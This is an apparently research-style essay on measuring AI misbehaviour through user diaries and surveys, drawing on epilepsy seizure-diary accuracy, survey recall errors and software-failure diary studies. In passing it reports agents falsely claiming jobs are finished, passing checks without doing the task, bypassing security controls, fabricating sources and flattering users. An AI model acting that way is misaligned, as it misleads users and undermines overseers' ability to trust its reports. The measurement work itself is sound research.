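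Those results come from 58 patients who had at least one seizure and made at least one diary entry. In this group, patients with more frequent seizures recorded a smaller share of them (a rank correlation of −0.63). Zabler and colleagues suggest diary fatigue as the reason, but part of the correlation probably comes from selecting only patients who had made an entry. A patient with one seizure was included only if he made an entry, and if that entry was correct, he had recorded 100 percent of his seizures, while a patient with 20 seizures could miss most of them and still be included.

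### Entries with no seizure behind them

Patients also record seizures that do not appear on the EEG. In *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?* (Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker, 2023), 42 adults reported 759 absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness. Only 24 percent of the reports matched a seizure on the EEG. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that some patients may have been over-attentive for fear of missing a seizure.

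For 22 of these adults, the researchers could also check hospital video for unreported seizures. The patients had reported only 26 percent of the seizures that the cameras and electrodes recorded. Ten patients over-reported, nine under-reported, one did both and two reported correctly. Misreporting in this group therefore came mostly from individuals erring in one direction, rather than from everyone being slightly inaccurate.

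Errors in opposite directions can make a total look right. If *N* real events produce *E* entries, the true entries number both *N* × *S* and *E* × *P*, where *S* is sensitivity and *P* is precision. So:

*E* / *N* = *S* / *P*

With a sensitivity of 0.26 and a precision of 0.24, a diary would contain 108 entries for every 100 seizures. The total would look accurate, but only 26 of the entries would be true. Pizarro and colleagues measured sensitivity and precision in overlapping groups of patients, so any actual diary may not have had this total. The example shows that researchers have to match individual entries with individual events, because a diary's total can be close to the true number even when most of its entries are false.

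Zabler and colleagues matched diary entries to an independent record, comparing 25 patients who used an app with 33 who used paper. Precision was 85.7 percent for the app and 66.9 percent for paper, while sensitivity was nearly the same, at 58.9 and 60.0 percent. The app may have encouraged people to think harder before reporting. However, patients chose which diary to use, and people who prefer an app may be more careful reporters. Also, only the app users got a notification every evening.

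Very few people account for the difference between the app and paper. Six of the 33 paper users made about three quarters of that group's false entries, so the result could have been quite different if those six had picked the app. When Zabler and colleagues included everyone who had either a seizure or a diary entry (89 people), precision fell to 79.5 percent for the app and 50.0 percent for paper, and sensitivity across both methods fell from 59.5 to 47.4 percent. This broader group includes 23 people who had seizures and recorded none, a failure that a diary study needs to count.

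False entries were far more common among people whom doctors had sent for diagnosis. *Over- and underreporting of seizures*, by Hannon, Fernandes and colleagues, analysed 21,024 events in 3,407 patients who had video and EEG monitoring outside hospital. Patients did not report 64 percent of their epileptic seizures, and most events had no visible sign on either the video or the EEG. *When seizure counts are not seizures*, by Cook, Richardson and Schulze-Bonhage (2026), says that 27 percent of the reported events were confirmed seizures, but that share includes seizures that only the reviewers found. By the counts in that paper, patients reported about 17,200 events, and 2,057 of them (12 percent) were epileptic seizures.

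A low figure is less surprising in such a group, since some of these patients may not have had epilepsy at all. Precision depends on how many real events there are to report as well as on how well people judge them. The earlier diary had 288 true entries and 72 false ones, a precision of 0.8. If the real events halve while the false entries stay the same, precision will drop to 0.67 even though people judge events as well as before. The number of entries will fall by 40 percent, less than the 50 percent fall in real events.

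### Months of recording at home

Hospital stays are short, and doctors may change patients' medication during them. Recorders implanted under the scalp now let researchers follow people at home for months. In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025) followed 10 adults this way for up to about 15 months.

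The team could not read all 71,984 hours of recordings closely, so they combined several searches. Software flagged possible seizures, and specialists checked them. The specialists also read the two hours before and after every diary entry, plus a random tenth of each recording as an audit sample. If the software had missed more than a fifth of a patient's seizures, they read that patient's whole recording. Had they looked only near diary entries, they would have confirmed many true entries but found almost none of the seizures that patients had not recorded, and the diaries would have appeared nearly complete.

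The recordings showed 754 seizures, of which the patients had reported 48 percent. Three of the 10 convulsive seizures were missing from the diaries. Of the 506 diary entries made while the recorder was running, 140 had no matching seizure in the recordings. Some of these may still have been real, because patients described 95 of them as seizures with full awareness, which even a full set of scalp electrodes often fails to detect, and this recorder covered only one side of the head.

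Averages don't show how much the patients differed. The researchers gave each patient's diary an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision and equals 1 when both are perfect. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. One patient's diary suggested a strong daily cycle of seizures, but the recording showed no such cycle, and the patient had left out many night-time seizures. Patients often recorded only one seizure from a cluster.

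Longer monitoring has found even larger gaps between diaries and device records. *Seizure Diaries and Forecasting With Wearables* (Brinkmann, Karoly and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study that used electrodes inside the skull. Some people in that study reported no seizures in months when the device recorded hundreds.

The largest of these comparisons, *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram* (Viana, McWilliam and colleagues, 2026), is also the most useful for judging trends, because it examined what happened when treatment changed. It pooled data on 65 adults from nine centres. The EEG recorders captured 9,190 seizures, about twice the 4,850 events in the diaries. The real gap may be wider, since the median patient's recorder ran only 81 percent of the time.

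The researchers compared seizures before and after 160 medication changes, using windows of 7, 14 or 30 days, and classified each comparison as a rise, a fall or no change. The diary and the recorder gave different results in 36 to 50 percent of cases, and in 11 to 21 percent one showed a rise while the other showed a fall. With 7-day windows, the median time for seizures to return to their earlier number after a dose reduction was 7 days according to the recorder and 13 days according to the diary.

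For whole groups, the evidence against diaries is weaker. In statistical models, changes were larger on the recorder than in the diary, in the direction expected from the medication, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates ranged from 5 to 38 percent, so diaries may track a group's average trend fairly well or understate it considerably.

Viana and colleagues also counted each patient's seizures and diary entries in successive periods. The median correlation between the two counts was 0.45 for weeks, 0.39 for fortnights and 0.53 for 30-day periods, which they consider inconsistent with a simple fixed ratio. These correlations are weaker evidence against a fixed ratio than they look, because chance alone would keep them well below 1 even if the underlying ratio were fixed.

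Suppose that seizures occur at random, at a steady average of *m* a week, and that the patient records each one with the same probability *S*. Suppose that false entries also occur at random. The weekly number of seizures then has a variance of *m*, and the weekly number of entries has a variance of *mS*/*P*. Only the true entries link the two counts, so their covariance is *mS*. The correlation is:

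*mS* / √(*m* × *mS*/*P*) = √(*S* × *P*)

With the 15-month study's sensitivity of 0.48 and precision of 0.72, the expected correlation is 0.59 for an imaginary patient whose accuracy never changes. The observed medians are somewhat lower. Real seizures tend to cluster, which should raise the expected correlation, so patients' accuracy probably did vary over time, though the correlations do not show by how much.

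### Why one multiplier does not repair the count

The recorders showed about twice as many seizures as the diaries, but the right multiplier differs widely between studies, so doubling every diary count would be unreliable. The table gives the number of recorded seizures per diary entry, the multiplier that would have corrected each study's total. It includes the UMPIRE trial of recorders on both sides of the head. Cook and colleagues report that 31 percent of diary entries in that trial matched a seizure and that patients left out 56 percent of seizures.

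| Study | Sensitivity | Precision | Seizures per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannon and colleagues, referred for diagnosis | 36% | 12% | 0.33 |
| UMPIRE trial | 44% | 31% | 0.70 |
| Zabler and colleagues, paper | 60% | 67% | 1.12 |
| Zabler and colleagues, app | 59% | 86% | 1.45 |
| Viana and colleagues, 15 months | 48% | 72% | 1.49 |
| Viana and colleagues, nine centres | – | – | 1.89 |

Applying the 1.89 ratio to patients like Hannon and colleagues' would nearly double a count that was already three times too high. Even in the nine-centre study, the models of the periods around medication changes gave higher ratios, between 2.2 and 3.4.

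A multiplier measured in the same patients can also become wrong when the mix of events changes. Hoppe and colleagues' percentages imply that about 44 of every 100 seizures began in sleep. Their patients recorded 14.2 percent of those and 68 percent of the rest, which gives about 44 diary entries for every 100 seizures and a multiplier of 2.26. Suppose that one drug halves the seizures that begin while patients are awake, and another halves those that begin in sleep. This example ignores false entries.

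| | Real seizures | Diary entries | Entries × 2.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 100 | 44.3 | 100 |
| Waking seizures halved | 72 | 25.3 | 57 |
| Sleep seizures halved | 78 | 41.2 | 93 |

After correction, the first drug appears to cut seizures by 43 percent and the second by 7 percent, when the true reductions are 28 and 22 percent. The whole error comes from using one multiplier for both kinds of seizure.

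Multiplying the count cannot correct an empty diary either, because any multiple of zero is zero. Viana and colleagues found in the nine-centre study that recorders often detected seizures in periods when a patient's diary showed none, and they expect recorders to be most useful for these patients.

If a diary miscounts incidents by the same factor every month, the percentage change between months is still correct. But researchers can't tell from the diary alone whether its accuracy stayed constant. *Enabling endpoint development for interventional clinical trials in individuals with Angelman syndrome* describes a study of a genetic disorder in which caregivers recorded 631 seizures in an app. Most participants with reported seizures had more recorded in their first 90 days than in their last 90. The app had no way to confirm that a day had been free of seizures, so the researchers could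 not measure whether caregivers had kept up the diary. They saw no obvious reason for seizures to become less frequent, so they suspected that recording had declined.

Hoppe and colleagues recommend that clinical trials show that diary accuracy stays unchanged in a subgroup of patients under EEG monitoring. A study of AI incidents could do the same by reviewing some diarists' transcripts throughout the study.

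### How far a transcript resembles a brain recording

A reviewer reading an AI transcript needs to know what the user wanted, whereas a specialist reading an EEG only looks for a known electrical pattern. If an agent deletes a folder, that may be misbehaviour or what the user meant by "clean this up". Two competent reviewers could disagree about it, and the user could disagree with both. So when a diary and a reviewer differ over an AI incident, the diary is less clearly wrong than a seizure diary that omits a seizure found on an EEG.

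Researchers using EEG still have to choose what counts as a seizure. *Under-sampling in epilepsy* notes that specialists see seizures as electrical patterns while patients see them as symptoms, and that the two rarely match perfectly. Pizarro and colleagues counted an unreported absence seizure only if the patient's behaviour visibly changed. The two studies by Viana and colleagues counted electrical seizures whether or not anyone could have perceived them, so patients may have been unable to notice some of the "missed" seizures. Researchers checking AI incident diaries would likewise have to decide whether to count incidents that leave no visible trace.

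Brain recordings, like transcripts, can be incomplete. In *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system*, a full set of scalp electrodes picked up 26 seizures, four of which were not clearly visible on a reduced set of two channels.

Some AI misbehaviour makes itself harder to notice, though it doesn't cloud the user's awareness as a seizure does. A false report that a job is finished gives the user a reason not to check. If an agent works while its user is asleep or in a meeting, the user may be about as likely to miss an incident as a patient is to miss a seizure at night. These parallels are plausible, but the epilepsy studies can't show how large the effect would be.

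Unlike patients, who cannot re-examine the previous night, AI users can often check what happened by opening the files an agent claims to have changed. Reminders made little or no difference in epilepsy, but they might therefore work for AI incidents if they ask users to check the agent's work as well as keep the diary. Such reminders would also cause reactivity.

Transcripts are independent only if the diarist does not choose which ones the researcher sees. Patients with implanted recorders could take off the external unit that stored the data, and in the 15-month study three of them recorded for fewer than 12 hours a day. Some habitually recorded only at certain times. AI users could similarly delete an embarrassing conversation or switch to a private account, so a study would have to save sessions automatically and log any it could not save.

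## Surveys that ask people to remember past incidents

Researchers can survey thousands of people about how often an AI system has misbehaved. Answering takes each person only a few minutes, while keeping a diary takes weeks of attention. The extra effort is worthwhile only if people remember past incidents badly. Researchers have for decades studied how well people remember events such as house repairs and crimes, and have recently begun to study what users remember about AI.

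### How memory changes a count

Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, describe two memory errors, one that raises a count and one, forgetting, that lowers it. People forget minor events more readily than major ones. In American health surveys that they review, people failed to report 10 percent of their overnight hospital stays but 36 percent of their doctor visits, counting those for routine check-ups and colds.

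Telescoping, in which people remember an event as more recent than it was, raises the count because they include events from before the period in question. An AI user who is asked in June about the past month might include a folder that an agent deleted in April. Sudman and Bradburn think people mostly err in this direction because they want to be helpful and, when in doubt, report too much. They compare telescoping to crop surveys in which field workers counted plants on an unclear boundary as inside the plot. The workers' counts were most inflated for small plots, and telescoping likewise inflates counts most for short recall periods.

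Sudman and Bradburn combine the two errors in a simple model. For a recall period of length *t*, the ratio of reported events to real ones is:

reported / real = *a* × e^(−*b*₁*t*) × (1 + log₁₀(*b*₂*t*) / *t*)

Here *b*₁ is the speed of forgetting, *b*₂ is the strength of telescoping, and *a* is the share of events that people would report if they forgot nothing. *a* falls below 1 when people are unwilling to mention some events or never knew about them.

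For grocery purchases, Sudman and Bradburn suggest values of 1 for *a*, 0.10 for *b*₁ and 4 for *b*₂, with time in weeks. With these values, people would report about 45 percent too many purchases when asked about the past week, 19 percent too many for two weeks, 13 percent too few for four weeks and 32 percent too few for six weeks. The errors cancel at about three weeks, but only for groceries. Sudman and Bradburn fitted curves for other goods by eye to three data points each, so the general shape is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

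A third distortion affects overall judgements, such as answers to "How well did your assistant behave this month?", more than it affects counts. When people sum up a long experience, they tend to give most weight to its worst and latest moments, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. Someone whose agent deleted a folder yesterday may call it unreliable after a month of otherwise good work, and a user who received flattering replies all month may call the same system fine because none of them was memorable.

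### Repairs and crimes counted from memory

The classic experiment on telescoping is Neter and Waksberg's 1964 study of house repairs for the US Census Bureau, which Sudman and Bradburn describe in detail. It compared ordinary interviews with "bounded" ones. To keep old repairs from being counted in the new period, the interviewer in a bounded interview reminds people of the repairs they reported last time, asks only about later ones, and checks the new list for duplicates.

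| Cost of repair | Past month | Past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | +29% | −20% |
| $20 to $99 | +62% | +21% |
| $100 and over | +56% | +32% |
| All repairs | +40% | about 0 |

*Number of repairs reported in ordinary interviews, relative to bounded ones.*

The six-month total looks accurate only because people forgot small repairs and included large ones that happened before the six months began, and these errors offset each other. A researcher who checked only the total would have trusted a list with too many expensive repairs and too few cheap ones. A six-month survey of AI users could likewise overcount deleted databases and undercount flattering replies.

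The figures in the table are based on the assumption that being tired of interviews did not make people report less in the bounded ones. If it did, the true excess is smaller. Neter and Waksberg's alternative estimate for the past month is 15 percent instead of 40.

Bounding corrects for telescoping but not for forgetting. Sudman and Bradburn therefore recommend bounding for major events, which people rarely forget, and prefer diaries for minor ones.

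The US crime victimisation survey uses the same technique on a much larger scale, interviewing households seven times at six-month intervals. The first interview has no earlier one to bound it, so until 2006 the survey left first interviews out of its estimates. It then began to include them, after scaling their crime rates down to the average of the later interviews.

That adjustment assumes that the later interviews are accurate. Berzofsky, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Survey Error Due to a Panel Design*, question this because reported crime keeps falling from one interview to the next. A "yes" in this survey leads to a long incident report, so people may learn to say "no", as they did in Eckman and colleagues' telephone survey. Berzofsky and colleagues suggest that the true rate lies between the first interview's rate, which telescoping inflates, and the second's, which fatigue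 may already have lowered. Their first attempt to correct both errors reduced the first-interview rates too much because they measured telescoping against later rates that fatigue had lowered.

The researchers had no independent record of the crimes. Their method assumes that the true crime rate is the same at every interview, although they acknowledge that taking part might lead people to avoid crime. Bounding is also hard to maintain. In one half-year of the survey, 31.5 percent of interviews were unbounded because they were the first or because the person had moved in, reached the minimum age or missed the previous round.

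In a repeated survey about AI, reports would probably also fall between the first round and the second, even if the systems behaved no better. Without bounding, a user who lost a database in January might report the loss in both March and June. RTI International (2014), a research institute that has worked on the crime survey, expects people to telescope serious crimes more than minor ones. If this holds for AI, the most serious incidents would be the most likely to be counted twice.

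### What users of AI agents remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users online about their memories of AI failures. They first asked each user to think of a time when they had used an agent and to describe anything that had gone wrong. Each user then considered five of the 23 kinds of failure. For each kind, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words based on Reddit posts, and said whether they had experienced it.

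Without the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the sort the researchers were studying, and these accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. With the scenarios, at least one person reported experiencing each kind. The number of people who recalled a kind unaided was almost unrelated to the share who recognised it from a scenario (rank correlation −0.06).

| Kind of failure | Raters who had experienced it | Share of failures in Reddit posts |
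|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 | 1.4% |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 | 1.3% |
| Unwarranted confidence | 13 of 17 | 3.6% |
| Running on without progress | 11 of 17 | 15.4% |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 of 17 | 1.3% |
| Passing a check without doing the task | 4 of 17 | 1.9% |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 | 2.5% |

Nobody mentioned flattery or excessive apology unaided, though 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it. It was also rare on Reddit, where the most common complaint was about agents that ran on without progress. People choose what to post on Reddit and may favour whatever frustrated them most. Mittal and colleagues conclude that unaided memories are no more reliable than Reddit posts for judging how common each kind of failure is.

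They argue that participants left out nine kinds because they could not recall them, since the scenarios showed that people had experienced every kind. But the survey asked for only one occasion per person, which limited how many kinds could come up. Suppose that all 23 kinds were equally common and that each of the 36 people with a specific account picked one of their experiences at random. With perfect memory, they would be expected to cover:

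23 × (1 − (22/23)^36) ≈ 18 kinds

Some kinds are surely more common than others, which would lower that number. Fourteen is not far below what respondents with perfect memory might report, so the missing kinds are only weak evidence of forgetting.

The absence of flattery is somewhat more informative. If flattery made up one in 23 incidents, there would be a 20 percent chance that none of the 36 people picked it, and if it made up a tenth, the chance would be about 2 percent. But people may have remembered the flattery and still not reported it, because the survey asked whether anything had gone wrong and many users might not think of an over-apologetic reply that way. In that case the incidents were lost at the judging step of the four links, and better memory would not have helped.

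The near-zero correlation is also less striking than it looks, because one question was about the first incident that came to mind and the other was about whether a kind of failure had ever happened to the person. Even if everyone had experienced a certain kind of failure once, it might not be the first incident that anyone remembered.

The small samples also add uncertainty. Each kind had only 14 to 17 raters, so a result of 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57 to 93 percent. With only 23 kinds, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.4. The data rule out a close match between unaided recall and recognition, but not a moderate one.

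The scenarios also don't provide a reference standard. People who recognise a failure are still relying on memory, and a vivid story can persuade them that something similar happened to them. Sudman and Bradburn found that such prompts reduce forgetting but can make telescoping worse. Mittal and colleagues required anyone who said "yes" to describe the latest case. This makes a careless "yes" less likely, but nobody checked the descriptions against session logs.

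The scenario question also did not specify a period, so telescoping could not move an incident into the wrong one. But the answers can't give a rate, because participants could say that a failure had happened "many times", "several times" or "once or twice" without any count of the sessions in which it could have happened.

Despite these weaknesses, the study gives good reason not to rank kinds of misbehaviour by how often users bring them up, but less reason to accept the ranking from the scenario-based figures as correct.

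### Failures that are hard to notice

People can only recognise a failure they noticed when it happened. In Mittal and colleagues' study, participants were more likely to report experiencing the kinds of failure that raters considered easy to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46). Flattery appears in the reply itself, while an agent may bypass a security control out of sight. The survey cannot show whether agents really flatter more often than they bypass controls, or whether they do both equally often and users miss most of the bypassing.

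Part of the rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing could arise because the familiar kinds of failure had more raters who had experienced them. Of the 365 ratings, 178 came from people who had not knowingly experienced the failure and had to imagine it. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it 0.60 points less severe on a five-point scale, and 0.48 points easier to notice, than those who merely found it plausible.

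Differences in raters' experience probably don't explain all of the variation in average severity. The share of raters with experience ranged from 7 to 88 percent, which would shift the average by only about half a point. The actual averages ranged from 1.83 for agents that misstated which tools they had to 4.24 for agents that bypassed security controls.

A more basic problem is that people only know they have experienced a failure if they noticed it at least once. Their ratings leave out any times they missed the same failure, so they may overestimate how easy it is to notice.

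### Misjudging what AI did to one's own work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared people's beliefs about AI with a measured result. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who listed tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the programmers recorded how long each one took.

The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), a result METR (2026) restates in a February update.

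This question was harder than how many times an agent misbehaved, because the programmers had to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, which they never saw. The trial is therefore weak evidence that people miscount incidents they noticed, but better evidence that even experienced users can form a confident and mistaken overall impression of an AI system. The programmers had recorded their time on each task, and comparing those times between the two randomised groups revealed a slowdown they had not perceived.

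The slowdown was found with older tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for ten of the original programmers and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for that reason. The follow-up therefore cannot show whether people still misjudge AI's effect by as much as they did in early 2025.

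In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable it made their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, but METR notes that consistency cannot show whether the answers were true.

Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the answers of two of them against their public work, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

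METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, though METR acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do different kinds of work. News about AI misbehaviour could similarly affect answers to an incident survey by leading people to remember more incidents or reinterpret old ones.

### What writing on the same day can repair

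A same-day diary greatly reduces forgetting because it shortens the time between noticing an incident and recording it. It also limits telescoping, since each entry is dated and earlier entries serve the same purpose as a bounding interview. A user who discovers a false report from the AI days later can still misdate the incident, but the session's transcript would usually show the correct date.

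In Sudman and Bradburn's model, shortening the recall period brings the forgetting term closer to 1 but leaves *a* unchanged. They estimated *a* at 0.9 for furniture and major appliances but only 0.5 for car supplies and servicing. The interviewers mostly spoke to housewives, and other members of the household often bought things for the car without telling them, so asking every evening would still have missed those purchases.

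An AI agent can leave its user just as uninformed. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, users noticed 384 and judged them to be misbehaviour. Suppose they forgot incidents as quickly as Neter and Waksberg's respondents forgot small repairs, for which Sudman and Bradburn estimated *b*₁ at 0.15 a month. Ignoring telescoping, a survey covering six months would then collect about 41 percent of the 384, or 156. A same-day diary could collect all 384 if users never skipped an entry, but it would still miss the 616 that users either didn't notice or didn't judge to be misbehaviour.

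Users saw some of those 616 incidents but did not consider them misbehaviour. Examples on the entry form might prompt users to report more of these, as the scenarios did for flattery. The rest left no visible trace or went unnoticed, so finding them requires checking what the agent did.

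## Diary studies of computer and AI failures

In the 1990s, software researchers checked what people reported against recordings of them at their computers. Most later diaries of computer trouble had no such recordings, and their totals depended heavily on the rules for making an entry. The same is true of the few diaries people have kept about AI systems.

### Users who report their own trouble with software

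*Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?* describes an experiment that Castillo and Hartson first presented in 1998. They wanted developers to hear about problems with released software without sending an expert to watch people use it. Twenty-four students, none of them studying computer science, each sat alone in a closed room and did six searches on a film website, such as finding the four latest films directed by Steven Spielberg. The experimenters asked them to click a button and fill in a form whenever they ran into difficulty, which they had all practised beforehand. The experimenters recorded each student's screen and voice, and watched every one-hour tape twice.

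The experimenters found 97 incidents on the tapes. The students reported 66 of them, and eight more that the experimenters could not see. With the tapes as the reference standard, the students' reports had a sensitivity of 68 percent and a precision of 89 percent. Castillo and Hartson thought the eight extra reports described real difficulties that never showed on the screen. If so, precision was higher than 89 percent, and the tapes were missing incidents too.

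Of the 31 incidents the students missed, 26 were of low severity, which implies that they reported 47 of the 52 more serious ones, or 90 percent. Castillo and Hartson also give a lower figure, 40 of 52. It probably covers only reports on which students and experimenters agreed about severity, because the breakdown it comes from adds up to 55 reports, the number on which they agreed.

These encouraging results probably overstate what users of AI agents would catch. A serious fault on a film website stops the search, so the user can hardly miss it, but a user can carry on unaware when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job. The students had also just been trained and had to stay alert for only an hour.

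Even under these conditions, participants didn't report incidents at the time they were told to. They sent 70 percent of their reports after finishing the task, and waited longest to report the most serious incidents, about four and a half minutes on average. These delays ruined a plan to automatically save the two minutes of screen activity before each report, since the clip would usually have missed the incident. A report took 5.4 minutes to write, almost twice as long as expected. At that rate, an AI user with ten incidents a week would spend 54 minutes writing them up.

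Users also seem better at describing incidents than at classifying them. *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification* found that people were poor at diagnosing their own incidents because proper classification required so much detail. But they supplied information that an expert observer would have missed. A diarist can describe what an agent did and why it was unwelcome, and leave the choice between "deception" and "exceeded permissions" to someone else.

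### Frustration diaries and the minimum of three

Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, revisited a 2004 finding by Ceaparu and colleagues that people lost half of their computer time to frustrating episodes. In the 2004 study, 59 students used a computer for at least an hour on their usual tasks and described each episode on a form, including how long they had spent solving the problem and recovering lost work. The students then watched 52 other people do the same and filled in the forms for them. The researchers asked everyone to provide at least three episodes.

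Hertzum and Hornbæk suspected that this minimum had inflated the count, so they dropped it. They had 234 paid online workers log frustrations during one hour of normal computer use and reminded them after any ten minutes without an entry. Workers could reply that nothing had happened.

| Study | People | Episodes per person | Computer time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceaparu and colleagues, own diary | 59 | 3.4 | 50% |
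| Ceaparu and colleagues, observed | 52 | 3.3 | 50% |
| Lazar and colleagues, 2006 | 50 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Hertzum and Hornbæk | 234 | 0.8 | 11–20% |

With no minimum to meet, 37 percent of the workers reported no frustration, and only eight of the 234 reported three or more episodes. Most people in the 2004 study may therefore have had to continue past the hour or include trivial incidents to reach their quota.

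The minimum is probably not the whole explanation, though. Lazar and colleagues apparently set none for their 50 professionals, who still lost 44 percent of their time, although their average of 2.98 episodes is so close to three that they may have had a target in mind. Hertzum and Hornbæk also recruited a different kind of participant and did not mention frustration in the invitation, and computers had had 17 years to improve. The fall from 50 percent to between 11 and 20 percent therefore can't be credited to better computers alone. Median frustration hardly changed and was still 7 on a nine-point scale.

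The width of that range also comes from the form. In thirty-three reports, workers recorded a loss of more than an hour within a one-hour session, partly because some had trouble setting the hours field to zero. The average loss was 11 percent when Hertzum and Hornbæk reset the hours in those reports to zero, and 20 percent when they counted each report as a full hour lost.

Dropping the minimum may have introduced the opposite error. If frustrations occurred randomly and independently, at the same average rate for everyone, the number of reports per person should follow a Poisson distribution.

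| Reports in the hour | Workers observed | Workers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 106 |
| One | 131 | 84 |
| Two | 9 | 33 |
| Three or more | 8 | 11 |

Far more people than expected reported exactly one episode, and far fewer reported two. Differences between people would make this even more surprising, since they should lead to more workers reporting none or several. Each report required four written answers of at least 50 characters, so some workers may have stopped after learning how much work an entry took, like the respondents in Eckman and colleagues' telephone survey. Others may have felt that they owed the researchers one report. People may also have logged a recurring problem only once.

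In 2004, the counts for people who kept their own diaries closely matched those for people whom others observed. Hertzum and Hornbæk take some reassurance from this, but it is weak evidence that either count was right, because both groups had the same minimum of three and the observers had just finished keeping a diary under that rule.

### The Misalignment Diary

The closest AI counterpart is the Misalignment Diary, which Arzberger and colleagues gave to 12 researchers who used large language models for research tasks such as reviewing literature and drafting text. For two weeks, the participants used a four-part form to record what they had wanted and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it, and how it ended, with the option to attach screenshots.

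A diary is more useful if it asks what the user did next, because it can then pick up failures that users repair without telling the AI. Analyses of logs, such as Tang and colleagues', miss these. Arzberger and colleagues' participants mostly reworded their requests, in one case "with a bit of angry wording". One started a new session to keep earlier prompts from contaminating the answer. Some did nothing, and one said she knew no prompting tricks and did not care to learn any.

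Several participants logged fabricated material, including nonexistent authors and links to invented sources. One asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American examples. Another complained that ChatGPT had called its corrections to some code "bulletproof" when they didn't work. Another spent longer prompting for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it. A few had nothing to report and were satisfied with the answers, which they attributed to the effort they had put into their prompts.

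The diary shows that these complaints occur in real research work, but it can't show how often, which Arzberger and colleagues didn't set out to measure. They used the entries to prepare workshops of about three hours, where each participant presented two entries and the group discussed which values were at stake and how users might want to intervene. They recruited participants through personal academic networks to get a range of disciplines and experience. They chose not to calculate how closely two coders agreed because they were interested in differences of interpretation.

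Twelve diaries are also too few to show that a problem is absent. If one researcher in ten would log a certain kind of misbehaviour within two weeks, there is a 28 percent chance (0.9^12) that none of the 12 would log it.

### What each rule for entries counts

Other AI diaries have recorded successful interactions as well as failures. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 blind people to use Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them, for ten days. Each participant had to submit at least 25 interactions, whether or not anything had gone wrong. They submitted 363 in total, between 22 and 48 per person, and considered at least 286 of them successful.

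Participants in this diary study submitted successes as well as failures, so a failure rate can be calculated, but they still chose which interactions to submit. Suppose someone has 40 interactions in ten days, eight of them failures, and submits 25. The true failure rate is 20 percent, but the submitted rate could be anything from 0 percent, if the person submits only successes, to 32 percent, if they include all eight failures. Someone short of the quota on the last day might also photograph something easy. Participants were not in a hurry in 85 percent of the submitted interactions. This may be because they seldom used the app in a hurry, or because they seldom stopped to submit an interaction when they were.

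In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) studied Social.AI, a social network on which every other "user" is an AI agent. Twenty people used it for a week and received a link to a daily log by email, so they could fill in at most 140 logs. Yu and colleagues sorted the contents by theme and counted 80 mentions of replies that were too much alike, by far the most common complaint. These mentions can't be counted as incidents, because a single remark that the agents "only agree with me" might sum up one reply or a whole day of replies.

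Users could choose critical agents, but even those tended to affirm them, so some of that agreement was misbehaviour by the users' own standard. The daily log shows that people noticed, but not whether the agents became more agreeable during the week or the users became more tired of it.

The diary in Chen and Hiniker's *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) limited how many entries participants could make. They interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, then offered them an optional diary. Twelve completed it, and another provided a full chat log instead. The diarists had a week to look back over the whole relationship and post screenshots in answer to 13 prompts about key moments, such as its beginning or a conversation with tension. They could skip any prompt, but earned more for completing more.

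Screenshots preserve the exact wording of a conversation, but they don't prevent diarists from choosing unrepresentative moments. One person may have had a single tense conversation and another a hundred, yet both can answer a prompt about tension with one screenshot. Paying per entry also gives people a reason to answer every prompt. The number of entries therefore mostly reflects the number of prompts and the diarist's willingness to share.

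Diary entries can also cover times when people didn't use a model. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), office workers who were going without language models recorded the prompts they would have entered and how they managed instead. Researchers could include similar entries in an incident diary to learn when users decide not to delegate a task.

### Disappointment, error and misbehaviour in one entry

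People log what bothers them, and only some of that is misbehaviour. The participant who got American examples said she had asked a very broad question, so her entry may describe a disappointment. One entry reports both code that didn't work, which is an error, and the system's claim that the code was bulletproof, which is arguably misbehaviour because it misinformed the user about the work. An invented source is harder to classify, because a reviewer could call it a mistake or could call it misbehaviour on the grounds that the system presented a nonexistent source as real.

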